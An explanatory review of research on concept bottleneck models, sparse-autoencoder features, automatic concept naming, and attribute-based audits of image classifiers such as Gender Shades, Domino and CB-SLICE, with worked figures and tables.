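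A concept bottleneck can classify images accurately even when its concept names have nothing to do with them. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) studied bottlenecks whose concept scores come from vision-language models instead of annotators. When they replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law, accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes was still over 85%.

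Many of these models calculate the concept scores as a weighted sum of the image features, W₁f(x), and the class scores as a weighted sum of the concept scores, W₂W₁f(x). Two weighted sums in a row are equivalent to a single one, so with enough concepts the model can learn the same rule as a classifier without concepts, whatever the concepts are named.

Tapli and colleagues prevent this collapse by adding a non-linear step before the concept scores. The scores could still be meaningless, because a few hundred arbitrary measurements of an image may be enough to identify its class. Tapli and colleagues also propose testing a concept list before training. For each image, they convert the concept scores into shares that add up to 1 and calculate the entropy, which is low when a few concepts dominate. Relevant lists should have lower entropy than random ones.

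### Is some leakage necessary?

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can be harmful but argues that trying to remove all of it is a mistake, because concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If a list for classifying animals leaves out "scales", a model that follows the list strictly will struggle to recognise reptiles, and users will choose a model without concepts. In this account, leakage is benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly to corrections. To encourage this, training should minimise the class error that remains when all the concepts have their true values. The leaked information then has to supplement the concepts without overriding them.

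PartImageNet has 40 labelled parts for 158 classes, and CBM-Bench reports that a classifier given the true part labels reaches only about 12% accuracy. "Hard" models pass only a yes or no for each concept to the class layer, while "soft" models pass decimals or vectors.

| Dataset | Hard models | Soft models | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
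| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

On PartImageNet, all the models predict the parts with 98% to 99% accuracy, so poor concept prediction does not explain the difference. The classifier is nearly useless without leakage, and most of its accuracy with leakage comes from information other than the presence or absence of the named parts.

The hard models also appear free of leakage on CUB, but CBM-Bench's measure can hardly detect any there. It measures leakage as how much more information each score carries about the species than the true label does. CUB's labels are species-level, so each already carries as much information about the species as a yes-or-no score of the same frequency can. The audit's 69% from rounded scores shows how much species information can still pass through.

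Espinosa Zarlenga also replies to the complaint that users cannot reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning, arguing that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. This seems wrong for the step from concepts to class. If a hard model identifies the 40 parts correctly but classifies only 10% of the images correctly, its rule over those parts still fully explains its decisions, including the wrong ones.

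The argument that leakage is benign is stronger when the aim is a useful model that people can correct. CEMs improve when they receive true concepts, despite their leakage. But on CUB, the corrections in such tests are usually species-level labels, and enough of them identify the species on their own. A birdwatcher who corrects one wing colour helps the model much less. The audit did not test corrections directly.

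A model could instead send the extra information through a separate path beside the concepts, where its contribution would be easier to measure, much like the residual in ELUDE. But Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that models with such unlabelled units barely responded to corrections. The separate path may carry its own version of the concept that a person has just corrected, a problem Koh and colleagues had foreseen.

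## Can concepts be found or labelled without human annotators?

A concept bottleneck needs a list of concepts and labels for them on the training images. Researchers have tried to avoid this work in two ways. Some let an algorithm find recurring patterns in a network and name them afterwards. Others start from a list of words and have another model label the images.

### Clusters of image pieces

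TCAV can test only the concepts that a person thinks of. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, take the candidates from the images of the class instead. Their method is called ACE, short for Automated Concept-based Explanation. For the class "police van", the steps are:

1. Take 50 images of police vans and cut each one up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The pieces then range from whole objects to patches of texture.
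2. Resize each piece to fill the network's input, run it through the network and record the activations at a late layer.
3. Group pieces with similar activations into clusters, and discard pieces that fit their cluster poorly.
4. Compute a TCAV score for each cluster, using its pieces as the concept examples.

Ghorbani and colleagues explained 100 classes of an ImageNet classifier this way. For "police van", the tyres and the police logo were important, but the asphalt was not. For "basketball", the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball. This may be because 48 of the 50 basketball training images they inspected contained a jersey.

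ACE uses the network's activations, rather than an annotator, to determine which image pieces belong together. People find the resulting groups coherent. When thirty participants were asked to pick the odd one out of six images, they were right 99% of the time with ACE's clusters and 97% with hand-labelled concepts from Broden. They agreed less on what to call a cluster. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head", which would give two different explanations of the same class.

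ACE misses concepts that do not fill a piece of the image, such as dim lighting, and concepts that are rare among the 50 images. If only one of the 50 police van images had a watermark, step 3 would probably discard the watermark as an outlier, even if it determined how the network classified that image.

The clusters it does find affect the network's predictions. The classifier reached about 80% of its original accuracy when only the five most important concepts were visible, which is a rough check of whether the set is complete. Removing those five made it misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously got right. These tests are more direct than TCAV scores, but they have the same problem with masked images as Hide and Seek.

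### Sparse autoencoders

In ACE, each piece of an image belongs to one cluster, even if it shows something both striped and red. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows several concepts at once. It learns to rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list:

h = ReLU(W₁(a − b) + c)

â = W₂h + b

Here a is the list of activations for one input, h is the list of feature values, and â is the rebuilt version of a. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature in activation space, usually with length 1. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b and c to minimise the average over all inputs of

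(squared difference between a and â) + λ × (sum of the feature values)

This formula contains no labels. The λ term pushes most feature values to zero. A common variant called TopK drops the term and keeps only the K largest values.

Suppose a layer has two activations, b is zero, and the SAE has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). There are then two exact ways to rebuild the activations (3, 4):

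(3, 4) = 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1)

(3, 4) = 5 × (0.6, 0.8)

The penalty is 7λ for the version with two features and 5λ for the version with one, so training favours the single feature. An SAE can therefore have more features than the layer has activations while using only a few for each input. Researchers hope that a direction which helps rebuild many inputs, each from only a few features, corresponds to something those inputs have in common, but the formula doesn't guarantee that a person would recognise it.

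De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, trained an SAE on the 512 activations in the last hidden layer of a bird classifier. On average, fewer than 8 features were active per photograph, yet the activations reconstructed from them preserved 98.4% of the classifier's accuracy. A few features can therefore hold nearly all the information the classifier needs to identify a bird, but the SAE doesn't label them.

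### Names from a word list

In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on the image embeddings of CLIP, a vision-language model, and named the autoencoder's features automatically. Because CLIP places images and text in a shared space, they could compare each feature's direction with the vectors for 20,000 common English words and name the feature after the closest word. They then used the same named features as the concept layer for four classification tasks, including Places365, which has 365 scene categories.

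With one version of CLIP, this bottleneck reached 53.5% on Places365, compared with 53.4% for a linear classifier on CLIP's original features. However, such a bottleneck can use a great many concepts for each decision, and limiting it to a few makes the classifier much less accurate. De Santis and colleagues trained versions in which about five concepts, on average, made up 95% of the contributions to a class score. Accuracy on ImageNet was 46.7%, whereas Rao and colleagues had reported 72.9% without this limit.

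The word list and CLIP replace the human annotator, and the new errors typically occur because the list lacks the right word. When Rao and colleagues removed "bridge" from the list, two bridge features were named "prague" and "lisbon", after cities with prominent bridges. Adding "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list gave each feature a more precise name. An explanation that mentioned Prague would mislead readers, even though the feature would be the same.

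Other features have no suitable name. In a user study, people found the SAE's features more consistent than CLIP's single units, but they gave low ratings to features whose directions were far from any word. This suggests that some of these features match no human concept. The method still names them with the closest word, so it is hard to judge a name without its similarity score.

Two further tests gave mixed results. In the first, Rao and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs in which land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water. Keeping only the concepts with bird-related names raised its accuracy on mixed backgrounds from 82.8% to 89.4%, so the names were good enough to use for selecting concepts. In the second, they compared the named features with human attribute labels for scenes. The overlap (intersection over union) was 18.3%, compared with 22.0% when they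 searched for the attributes directly with CLIP, so the SAE didn't help when the researchers already knew which concepts they wanted.

### Features that change between training runs

The features an SAE learns depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, with the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets these weights. They then paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both W₁ and W₂, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

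Only 42% of about 32,000 features were shared. In a larger SAE for the language model Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, 30% were shared. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of each SAE's features had no counterpart in the other eight. The exact similarity cut-off makes fairly little difference because most pairs of features were either very similar or clearly different.

Some of the unshared features are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test. The feature had a similarity of only 0.10 to its partner in the other SAE. A single training run can therefore miss a concept that people would readily name.

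*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported, based on two seeds, that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose suggest that the SAE's design explains part of the disagreement. SAEs with the λ penalty were more stable than TopK ones, and small SAEs were more stable than large ones.

Later work makes the instability look less serious. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) finds that stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface forms in the text. As a group, however, they reflect a part of activation space that reappears from run to run. Two runs may describe the same plane with different pairs of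 axes, just as the residual in ELUDE could be rotated without changing its predictions. In that case, names given to the axes in one run would not carry over to the other.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that there may be a correct list of features to find. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg assume that every activation vector is a sum of a few "atomic" features, and prove that, under certain conditions, larger SAEs recover more of these, starting with the most common. They tested this on two models that turn text into vectors. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 features had counterparts in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. Principal components, the directions of greatest variation, mostly had no match.

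These experiments changed the size and the training text, so they do not refute the finding about seeds. The two sets of results are consistent if common features tend to recur and many rare ones do not. An SAE explanation of "bedroom" would then probably include beds in every run. A rare feature that appears in only one run needs confirmation from another, and a feature's absence from one run does not show that the network lacks it. Both sets of figures come from text models, so the rates for image classifiers could differ.

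### Starting from words

CLIP-Dissect also uses CLIP and a word list, but it names the units of an ordinary network. It needs only unlabelled images, which it runs through both the network and CLIP. CLIP scores how well each word fits each image, and CLIP-Dissect names each unit after the word whose scores best match the unit's activations, especially on the images that activate it most. CLIP's scores replace the outlines in Broden, so systematic errors in the scores can lead to wrong names.

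Label-free concept bottlenecks apply the same idea to a whole classifier. A language model lists concepts that might help to recognise each class, and CLIP scores how well each training image matches each concept. A concept layer on top of an existing network then learns to reproduce those scores, and a weighted sum of the layer's concept scores gives the class. A post-hoc bottleneck normally needs example images to find its CAVs, but if the network is CLIP itself, CLIP's vector for a word can replace the CAV.

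The list of concepts is a new source of error in these methods. De Santis and colleagues mention concepts such as "spicy" and "loud", which no photograph can show. For a dataset of skin lesions, the suggested concepts included "warm to the touch" and "medical report". CLIP scores these phrases just as it scores "bed", and a classifier can use the scores regardless of what they measure, as Tapli and colleagues showed with terms from Roman law.

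Concept induction extends the vocabulary by logical reasoning instead of a vision-language model. It uses a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. It compares images that activate a unit strongly with images that do not, and searches the hierarchy for a class that covers the objects in the first set but not those in the second. If the strongly activating images contain cups, plates and saucepans, the result might be "kitchenware", even if nobody has used that label. But the search requires labels for the objects in each image. If those labels come from a dataset such as ADE20k, the method can generalise from them but cannot recover an object the annotators left out.

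### Two pipelines in which a language model writes the labels

De Santis and colleagues combine discovery with automatic labelling. For each feature of their SAE, they show GPT-4.1, a language model that accepts images, 10 images that activate the feature, with the parts responsible highlighted, and 10 that do not. GPT-4.1 then proposes a name for the feature. They treat this name as a hypothesis, so they also have GPT-4.1 label up to 1,000 images per concept as showing the named thing or not. They train a new concept layer on these labels, and it replaces the SAE in the final classifier.

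With about five concepts contributing to each class score, this bottleneck correctly identified 73.7% of the birds in CUB, compared with 76.7% for the original network and 58.1% for a label-free bottleneck. Labelling cost about $0.14 per concept, or $370 for the 2,648 concepts used for ImageNet, whereas Pascal's pixel labels had taken months of work.

De Santis and colleagues used GPT-4.1 in place of human annotators, so its mistakes become a new source of error. They compared its answers with CUB's human labels for 293 attributes, using 25 images for each. Its answers matched 69.5% of the labels when it was given the images in a grid of 25, and 74.0% when it was given them one at a time. They used the grid because single images would have raised the cost for ImageNet to $9,250. The human labels are also unreliable, so some of the disagreements are probably the annotators' mistakes. The 69.5%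 is hard to judge without knowing how common the attributes were, since always answering "absent" would score 90% if one image in ten had the attribute.

The new concept layer predicted GPT-4.1's labels well, with an average AUC of 0.90 on the bird dataset. De Santis and colleagues point out that this shows only that the labels are consistent and learnable. The layer could also learn a mistake that GPT-4.1 makes consistently. In the skin dataset, for example, some concepts for moles referred to skin tone, probably because GPT-4.1 had over-interpreted the highlighting around the mole.

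The classifier's accuracy is not a reliable check on the concept names either. De Santis and colleagues also replaced the concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza" and had GPT-4.1 label the images for those. The real concepts gave better accuracy in short explanations, but the random phrases did about as well once ten or more concepts contributed to a score. De Santis and colleagues attribute this to leakage.

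Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, start from chosen concepts and have a language model write the examples as well as the labels. Their concepts are ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. For each one:

1. They write a definition of the concept.
2. GPT-4o receives a passage from an old book and writes two new texts with the same sentence structure, one with the concept and one without.
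3. GPT-4o then labels every text again, using a prompt that the researchers refine until it is over 90% accurate on at least 360 texts labelled by hand.
4. They keep only the pairs whose two labels differ, and train a linear probe on another language model's activations for these texts.

This produced between 8,296 and 15,350 texts per concept. Probes for ambition reached 91% to 92% accuracy in the middle and last layers of Llama 3 8B, while probes trained on random labels stayed near 50%.

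The two kinds of text may differ in more than the concept. A probe reached 87% for ambition using just the average of the initial word vectors, before the model had combined the words. Word choice alone is therefore enough to predict most of the labels, and a probe could learn the vocabulary of ambition instead of the concept. Another test partly addresses this problem. In 50 generated stories, ambition appeared only in two sentences that linked the paragraphs, and the probe's average output rose above 0.5 around those sentences and fell again afterwards. But GPT-4o also wrote and labelled these stories, so similar wording could still have helped the probe. Like any probe, this one shows only that a concept can be decoded, which doesn't establish that the model uses it.

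### Known and unknown concepts

Abdelwahab and colleagues reject SAEs for this purpose because a user cannot choose which concepts an SAE will find. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large comparisons that also provide evidence against using SAEs for chosen concepts. In the first, Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than those trained directly on the language model's activations, even with few examples or noisy labels. In the second, Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods detected them better than an SAE. Prompting and further training were also better than SAEs at making a model write about a given concept. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs a lower priority.

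Peng, Movva and colleagues accept these findings but argue that they concern only known concepts, which the researcher specifies in advance. An SAE has no advantage for known concepts, because its features reconstruct the activations imperfectly and cannot contain more information than the activations do. They argue that an SAE's strength is finding unknown concepts. A concept is unknown if the researcher cannot say beforehand that it will answer the question, even if the concept is familiar.

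Peng, Movva and colleagues give the example of a language model that completed a rhyming couplet with "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and experiments that intervened on the model supported this. A probe could have detected "rabbit" too, but only if someone had thought to train one. They add that a discovery does not require a perfect SAE. If a feature suggests that headlines about protests attract more readers, researchers can label which headlines are about protests and test whether this is true.

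The distinction is useful but not strict. The paper also cites newer work in which SAEs perform well on known concepts, especially when researchers select the features carefully. SAEs are also limited as a tool for discovery, because the unshared features in Paulo and Belrose's experiment show that an SAE's list of features is incomplete. For the scene classifier, this suggests that a probe or an edited image is the better way to test whether the network uses beds, while an SAE might reveal that it also responds to wallpaper. The network could still respond to wallpaper even if the SAE's list didn't include it.

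### Testing names with generated images

Whatever produces a name, someone needs to check it. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, automate this with a model that generates images from text. To test the name "bed" for a unit, they generate images of beds and compare the unit's activations on these with its activations on ordinary control images. They report an AUC, which measures how reliably the unit ranks generated images above control images, and the mean activation difference, or MAD:

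MAD = (average activation on generated images − average on control images) ÷ standard deviation on control images

An AUC of 0.5 means the name is no better than chance. Kopf and colleagues first tried the method on output units, whose correct names are the classes themselves. Correct names scored 0.98 to 0.99 across four networks, and random names scored 0.44 to 0.49.

They then tested three naming methods on 50 random units from a late layer of each of six networks. INVERT chooses from a dataset's labels, CLIP-Dissect chooses from a word list, and MILAN generates free-form descriptions with an image-to-text model. The table gives the average AUC.

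| Network and training data | INVERT | CLIP-Dissect | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| DenseNet161, Places365 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

CLIP-Dissect is about as good as INVERT, which uses dataset labels, except on the two transformer networks, where each method did better on one. The AUC comparison may be biased towards INVERT, because INVERT picks its names by maximising AUC. By MAD, CLIP-Dissect did better on five of the six networks. For ResNet18, images of its chosen words activated the units 3.85 standard deviations above the control average, compared with 3.23 for INVERT.

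All the methods did worse on earlier layers, where units tend to respond to simple patterns that are hard to put into words. MILAN's low scores may also be partly due to the image generator, because descriptions such as "white areas" and "similar patterns" are difficult to turn into images.

CoSy can accept names that are too narrow. If a unit responds to all pets, generated images of dogs will activate it more than most control images do, so "dog" will get a high score even though it leaves out cats. The Mechanical Turk check of Network Dissection could accept names that are too broad, such as "animal" for the same unit. Using both tests would catch more errors than using either alone.

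### Has the dependence on labels gone, or has it moved?

The best argument that explanations no longer depend on labelled concepts is that the labelled dataset no longer determines what they can contain. ACE found basketball jerseys that nobody had labelled. A model can also label the images on which a network was trained, which would avoid the mismatch between training images and labelled dataset that gave "bedroom" different explanations with ADE20k and Pascal. If a feature is discovered before it is named, a bad name does not change the feature or its measured effect on the class, so a user can correct the name later. Names from a word list are also about as accurate as names from dataset labels, by CoSy's measure.

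The best argument that it has moved is that people still supply the words and the standard for judging them.

| Method | What replaces the annotator | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | Clusters of activations | Images labelled with the class, and a name for each cluster |
| Discover-then-Name | An SAE and CLIP | The word list, and the captions from which CLIP learned |
| Label-free bottlenecks | A language model and CLIP | The text and captions from which both models learned |
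| De Santis and colleagues' pipeline | An SAE and GPT-4.1 | The human bird labels used to check GPT-4.1 |
| Abdelwahab and colleagues' pipeline | GPT-4o | A definition and at least 360 hand-labelled texts per concept |

CLIP learned to connect images with words from captions written mostly by people, so it is probably less reliable for things captions rarely mention. The choice of labelling model also matters, as Tokas and colleagues found when they replaced SigLIP with CLIP.

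The evidence indicates that finding features and measuring their effects no longer requires concept labels, but describing the features in words and checking those descriptions still depends on human judgement. This still greatly reduces annotation work, because people can concentrate on the concepts that turn out to matter. For "bedroom", they could label a few hundred images for each of the most influential concepts instead of annotating a whole vocabulary in advance.

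## What can an audit based on labelled attributes show, and what can it miss?

People also use labelled attributes to audit a model by testing how it performs on different groups of inputs. An audit needs only the model's outputs, so outsiders can test a commercial product without seeing its activations. An auditor can sort test images by an attribute and compare error rates between the groups, or change the attribute in each image and compare the outputs before and after. Sorting requires a label on every test image, and editing requires a reliable way to change that attribute without changing others.

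### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) audited commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled faces as male or female. Existing face collections were poorly suited to the test because people with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of another. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden.

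Three annotators labelled gender and skin type, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. They rated skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to estimate the risk of skin cancer. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. The table gives the error rates from April and May 2017, with approximate group sizes in brackets.

| Service | Everyone (1,270) | Darker women (271) | Darker men (318) | Lighter women (296) | Lighter men (385) |
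|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Most of the problem does not appear in the overall figures or in comparisons by a single attribute. IBM's service misclassified 20.3% of women and 22.4% of darker-skinned people, but 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would normally be the share of faces labelled "female" that belong to men. But the reported rates fit a simpler definition, the share of each group that the service misclassified. Under that definition, IBM's 34.7% error rate for the 271 darker-skinned women means 94 errors, about 61% of its total, which matches a figure in the paper's text.

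Researchers later found similar gaps in medicine. In 2022, Daneshjou and colleagues showed that leading models for skin conditions did noticeably worse on darker skin (described in *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026).

### Why group rates do not identify a cause

Suppose a classifier gets 30% of dim photographs wrong and 2% of well-lit ones, whatever the person's skin colour. If 60% of the photographs of darker-skinned people are dim, but only 10% of the photographs of lighter-skinned people, the error rates are

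Darker skin: 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 2% = 18.8%

Lighter skin: 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%

A classifier that responded to skin colour and ignored the lighting could produce the same two rates. An auditor with labels for lighting could compare dim photographs only with other dim photographs, and would find an error rate of 30% in both groups if the classifier responded to lighting and ignored skin colour. If every photograph of a darker-skinned person were dim and every other photograph well lit, the lighting labels would not help.

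Buolamwini and Gebru faced this problem because the European photographs tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose. They therefore repeated the comparison on only the 437 South African members, who had consistent photographs and a wide range of skin types. The services misclassified 23.8% to 36.0% of the darker women and none of the lighter women. There were only about 27 lighter women, so their true error rate could have been as high as 10%, still well below the rates for darker women.

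Image quality therefore does not explain most of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru add that skin colour may not fully explain it either, because darker skin may be correlated with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. A prospective buyer can act on the gap without knowing its cause, but fixing the service requires knowing it.

The labels also depend on judgement. The annotators inferred gender from names, titles and appearance, so an "error" means that the classifier disagreed with their perception. They estimated skin type from photographs instead of measuring it with an instrument, and merged six types into two partly to reduce the effect of labels that were off by one type. The scale has three types for people perceived as white, so it makes only coarse distinctions among everyone else.

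Random labelling mistakes make a gap in error rates between groups look smaller. If the true error rates are 20% and 2% in two equally large groups, and annotators put 10% of each group in the wrong one, the measured rates are 18.2% and 3.8%. Mistakes that are not random can make the gap look larger or smaller, for instance if the annotators and the model both have trouble with the same dim photographs.

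### Too many groups and too few images

Gender Shades compared four groups. Every additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number, so ten attributes make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups, and 10,000 test images leave about ten in each. If the true error rate is 5%, the standard error of a group's measured rate is

√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 9.8) ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points

If each group has ten images and the true error rate is 5% everywhere, the standard error of a group's measured rate is larger than the rate. About 60% of the 1,024 groups would show no errors, while about 88 groups would show an error rate of 20% or more by chance. To reduce the standard error to 1 point, an auditor would need 475 images per group, or nearly half a million in total. Some groups would also be empty, because attributes are unevenly distributed. CelebA has 202,599 photographs, but its 40 attributes allow more than a trillion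 combinations.

An auditor can limit the comparison to pairs of attributes. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, and each pair divides the 10,000 images into four groups averaging 2,500, which brings the standard error below half a percentage point. A failure that requires three attributes together would then look smaller than it is, because each group mixes images with and without the third attribute.

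More images do not help if nobody has labelled the attribute that matters. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Some had learned to rely on chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition, so these models often missed collapsed lungs in patients without a drain. Hospital data may not record whether an X-ray shows a drain, and an auditor who sorted patients by age and sex could easily overlook the failure.

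### Gender cues that are on nobody's list

Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, give reasons to doubt that a long enough list of attributes could solve this. They trained classifiers to predict whether a person in a photograph was labelled "male" or "female", while hiding more and more of the image. The photographs came from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and the labels came from the words people used in captions, so they record perceived gender. An AUC of 50% would be no better than guessing.

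| What the classifier received | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole image | 93.4% |
| The person alone, on a black background | 92.7% |
| The image with the person's exact shape blacked out | 79.6% |
| A list of which of 80 objects are present | 75.4% |
| A white silhouette of the person | 74.8% |
| The image with a rectangle covering the person | 70.8% |
| The same kind of list for 30 randomly chosen objects | 66.8% |
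| Only the rectangle's size and position | 58.0% |
| The average amounts of red, green and blue | 58.0% |

Average colour probably works because many photographs of men show grassy sports fields, while many photographs of women are close-ups. Most of these signals also carried over to OpenImages, another large collection, where a classifier trained on COCO images with a rectangle over the person reached 60.7%.

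An auditor who compares error rates for men and women in such a collection is therefore also comparing different backgrounds, poses and colours. Matching the two groups on the labelled objects would remove only part of the difference. The experiment shows that these cues are available in the data. As Meister and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that a model trained for another task uses any of them.

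Meister and colleagues also examined a method that removes gender-revealing pixels to try to keep a model from detecting gender. Of the pixels it removed, 76.8% were in the background, which they take as evidence that the method mostly removes information from the scene. But a person fills only about 13% to 18% of a COCO image on average. If each image contained one person, removing pixels at random would take about 82% to 87% of them from the background, so the method does concentrate on people to some extent. Their stronger objection is practical, that the method blacked out about a fifth of the background, which a model may need for recognising objects.

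### Would an explanation reveal an unsuspected cue?

An auditor without the right label might hope that an explanation of the model would point to the cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by planting cues on purpose. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then checked that each model had really learned the cue:

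spurious score = share of images that the model moves into the cue's class when someone adds the cue

The calculation excludes images the model already assigned to that class. Models that scored above 0.85 counted as relying on the cue, and models that scored below 0.1 for every cue counted as normal.

When the researchers knew what to look for, explanations helped them detect visible cues. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when someone supplied them as concepts, but not the blur. Heatmaps highlighted the tag in models that used it but also, to a lesser degree, in models that ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore not good evidence that a model uses it.

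The results were much worse when the cue was unknown. Adebayo and colleagues compared TCAV scores for the remaining concepts, such as clinical features of the bones, and could not distinguish the models that relied on a cue from the normal ones. With few concepts to compare, a non-significant test is weak evidence that the models don't differ, but the result is plausible because a network could learn to respond to a tag without changing how it responds to bones.

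Heatmaps for images without the tag did differ between the two kinds of model. For three of the four methods, their similarity was about 0.3 to 0.4, where 1 means identical. But someone auditing a single model has no normal version to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a more optimistic reply to *Post hoc Explanations*. It proposes a measure that works across all types of explanation and argues that some types may be effective for unknown cues.

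Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. They answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some had been told about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Model with cue, not told | Normal model, told | Model with cue, told |
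|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who saw TCAV results and knew about the cues rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for the others. However, heatmaps and TCAV lowered the median rating from 4 to 3 even among people who had not been told about the cues, so the explanations may have raised some doubt, though not enough for people to reject the model.

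### Editing one attribute in a face

When attributes occur together, an auditor can try to separate them by editing images. Meister and colleagues mention several studies that use image generators for this, including work on faces by Denton and colleagues (2019) and Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020). The auditor produces two versions of each face that differ in one attribute, such as skin colour, runs both through the model and averages the change in output over many faces. For the classifier that only had trouble with dim photographs, changing the skin colour while keeping the lighting fixed would have no effect.

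Pairs also give more precise estimates from a limited number of images. Suppose an auditor edits 1,000 faces, and the classifier misclassifies 30 of them only after the edit and 5 only before it. The error rate has risen by 2.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.6. If the same rise, from 10% to 12.5%, came from two separate groups of 1,000 people, the standard error would be about 1.4 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

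These advantages depend on the edit changing nothing else, which an image generator cannot guarantee. In CelebA, for example, an edit to blond hair may also change make-up. The auditor still has to choose which attribute to edit, so this design cannot reveal that a classifier relies on chest drains if nobody suspected it.

### Searching for groups on which a model fails

Another approach starts from the errors and looks for something they have in common. Domino does this in three steps:

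1. Place the images in a space shared with text, using a model such as CLIP.
2. Group images that are close together in this space and have similar true classes and similar predictions.
3. Describe each group with the text closest to it.

Domino needs the correct class of each example, but no attribute labels. To test it, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 cases in which a model failed on a known group. The group was rare in training, had unreliable class labels, or lacked a feature that usually accompanied the class. The data included photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave its exact name in 35%.

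Domino therefore missed most of the groups, even though they all matched labels in existing datasets. Its success rate could be lower for groups that no dataset labels. A search through many groups will also find some with high error rates by chance, as with the 88 misleading groups among 1,024, so an auditor should check a suspected group on new images. This usually means labelling those images for the suspected attribute.

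Konforti and colleagues argue that a description from an outside model such as CLIP may not match what the audited model is doing. Their method, CB-SLICE, works on concept bottleneck models. It takes the misclassified images, finds the concepts whose correction would most change the predicted class, and groups the images by their scores for those concepts. The table compares it with Domino on groups known to cause errors. Each known group is matched to the discovered group that fits it best, and the score is the share of that discovered group's ten most typical images that belong to the known group.

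| Dataset | Known failing groups | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land birds on water, water birds on land | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| CelebA | Blond men, women with heavy make-up | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| MetaShift | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | Two 1s that are not red, two 2s | 0.41 | 1.00 |

CB-SLICE also found an unplanned failure in the bird classifier, which mistook some land birds for water birds after predicting "medium size". The concept was a misleading clue because about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset were water birds.

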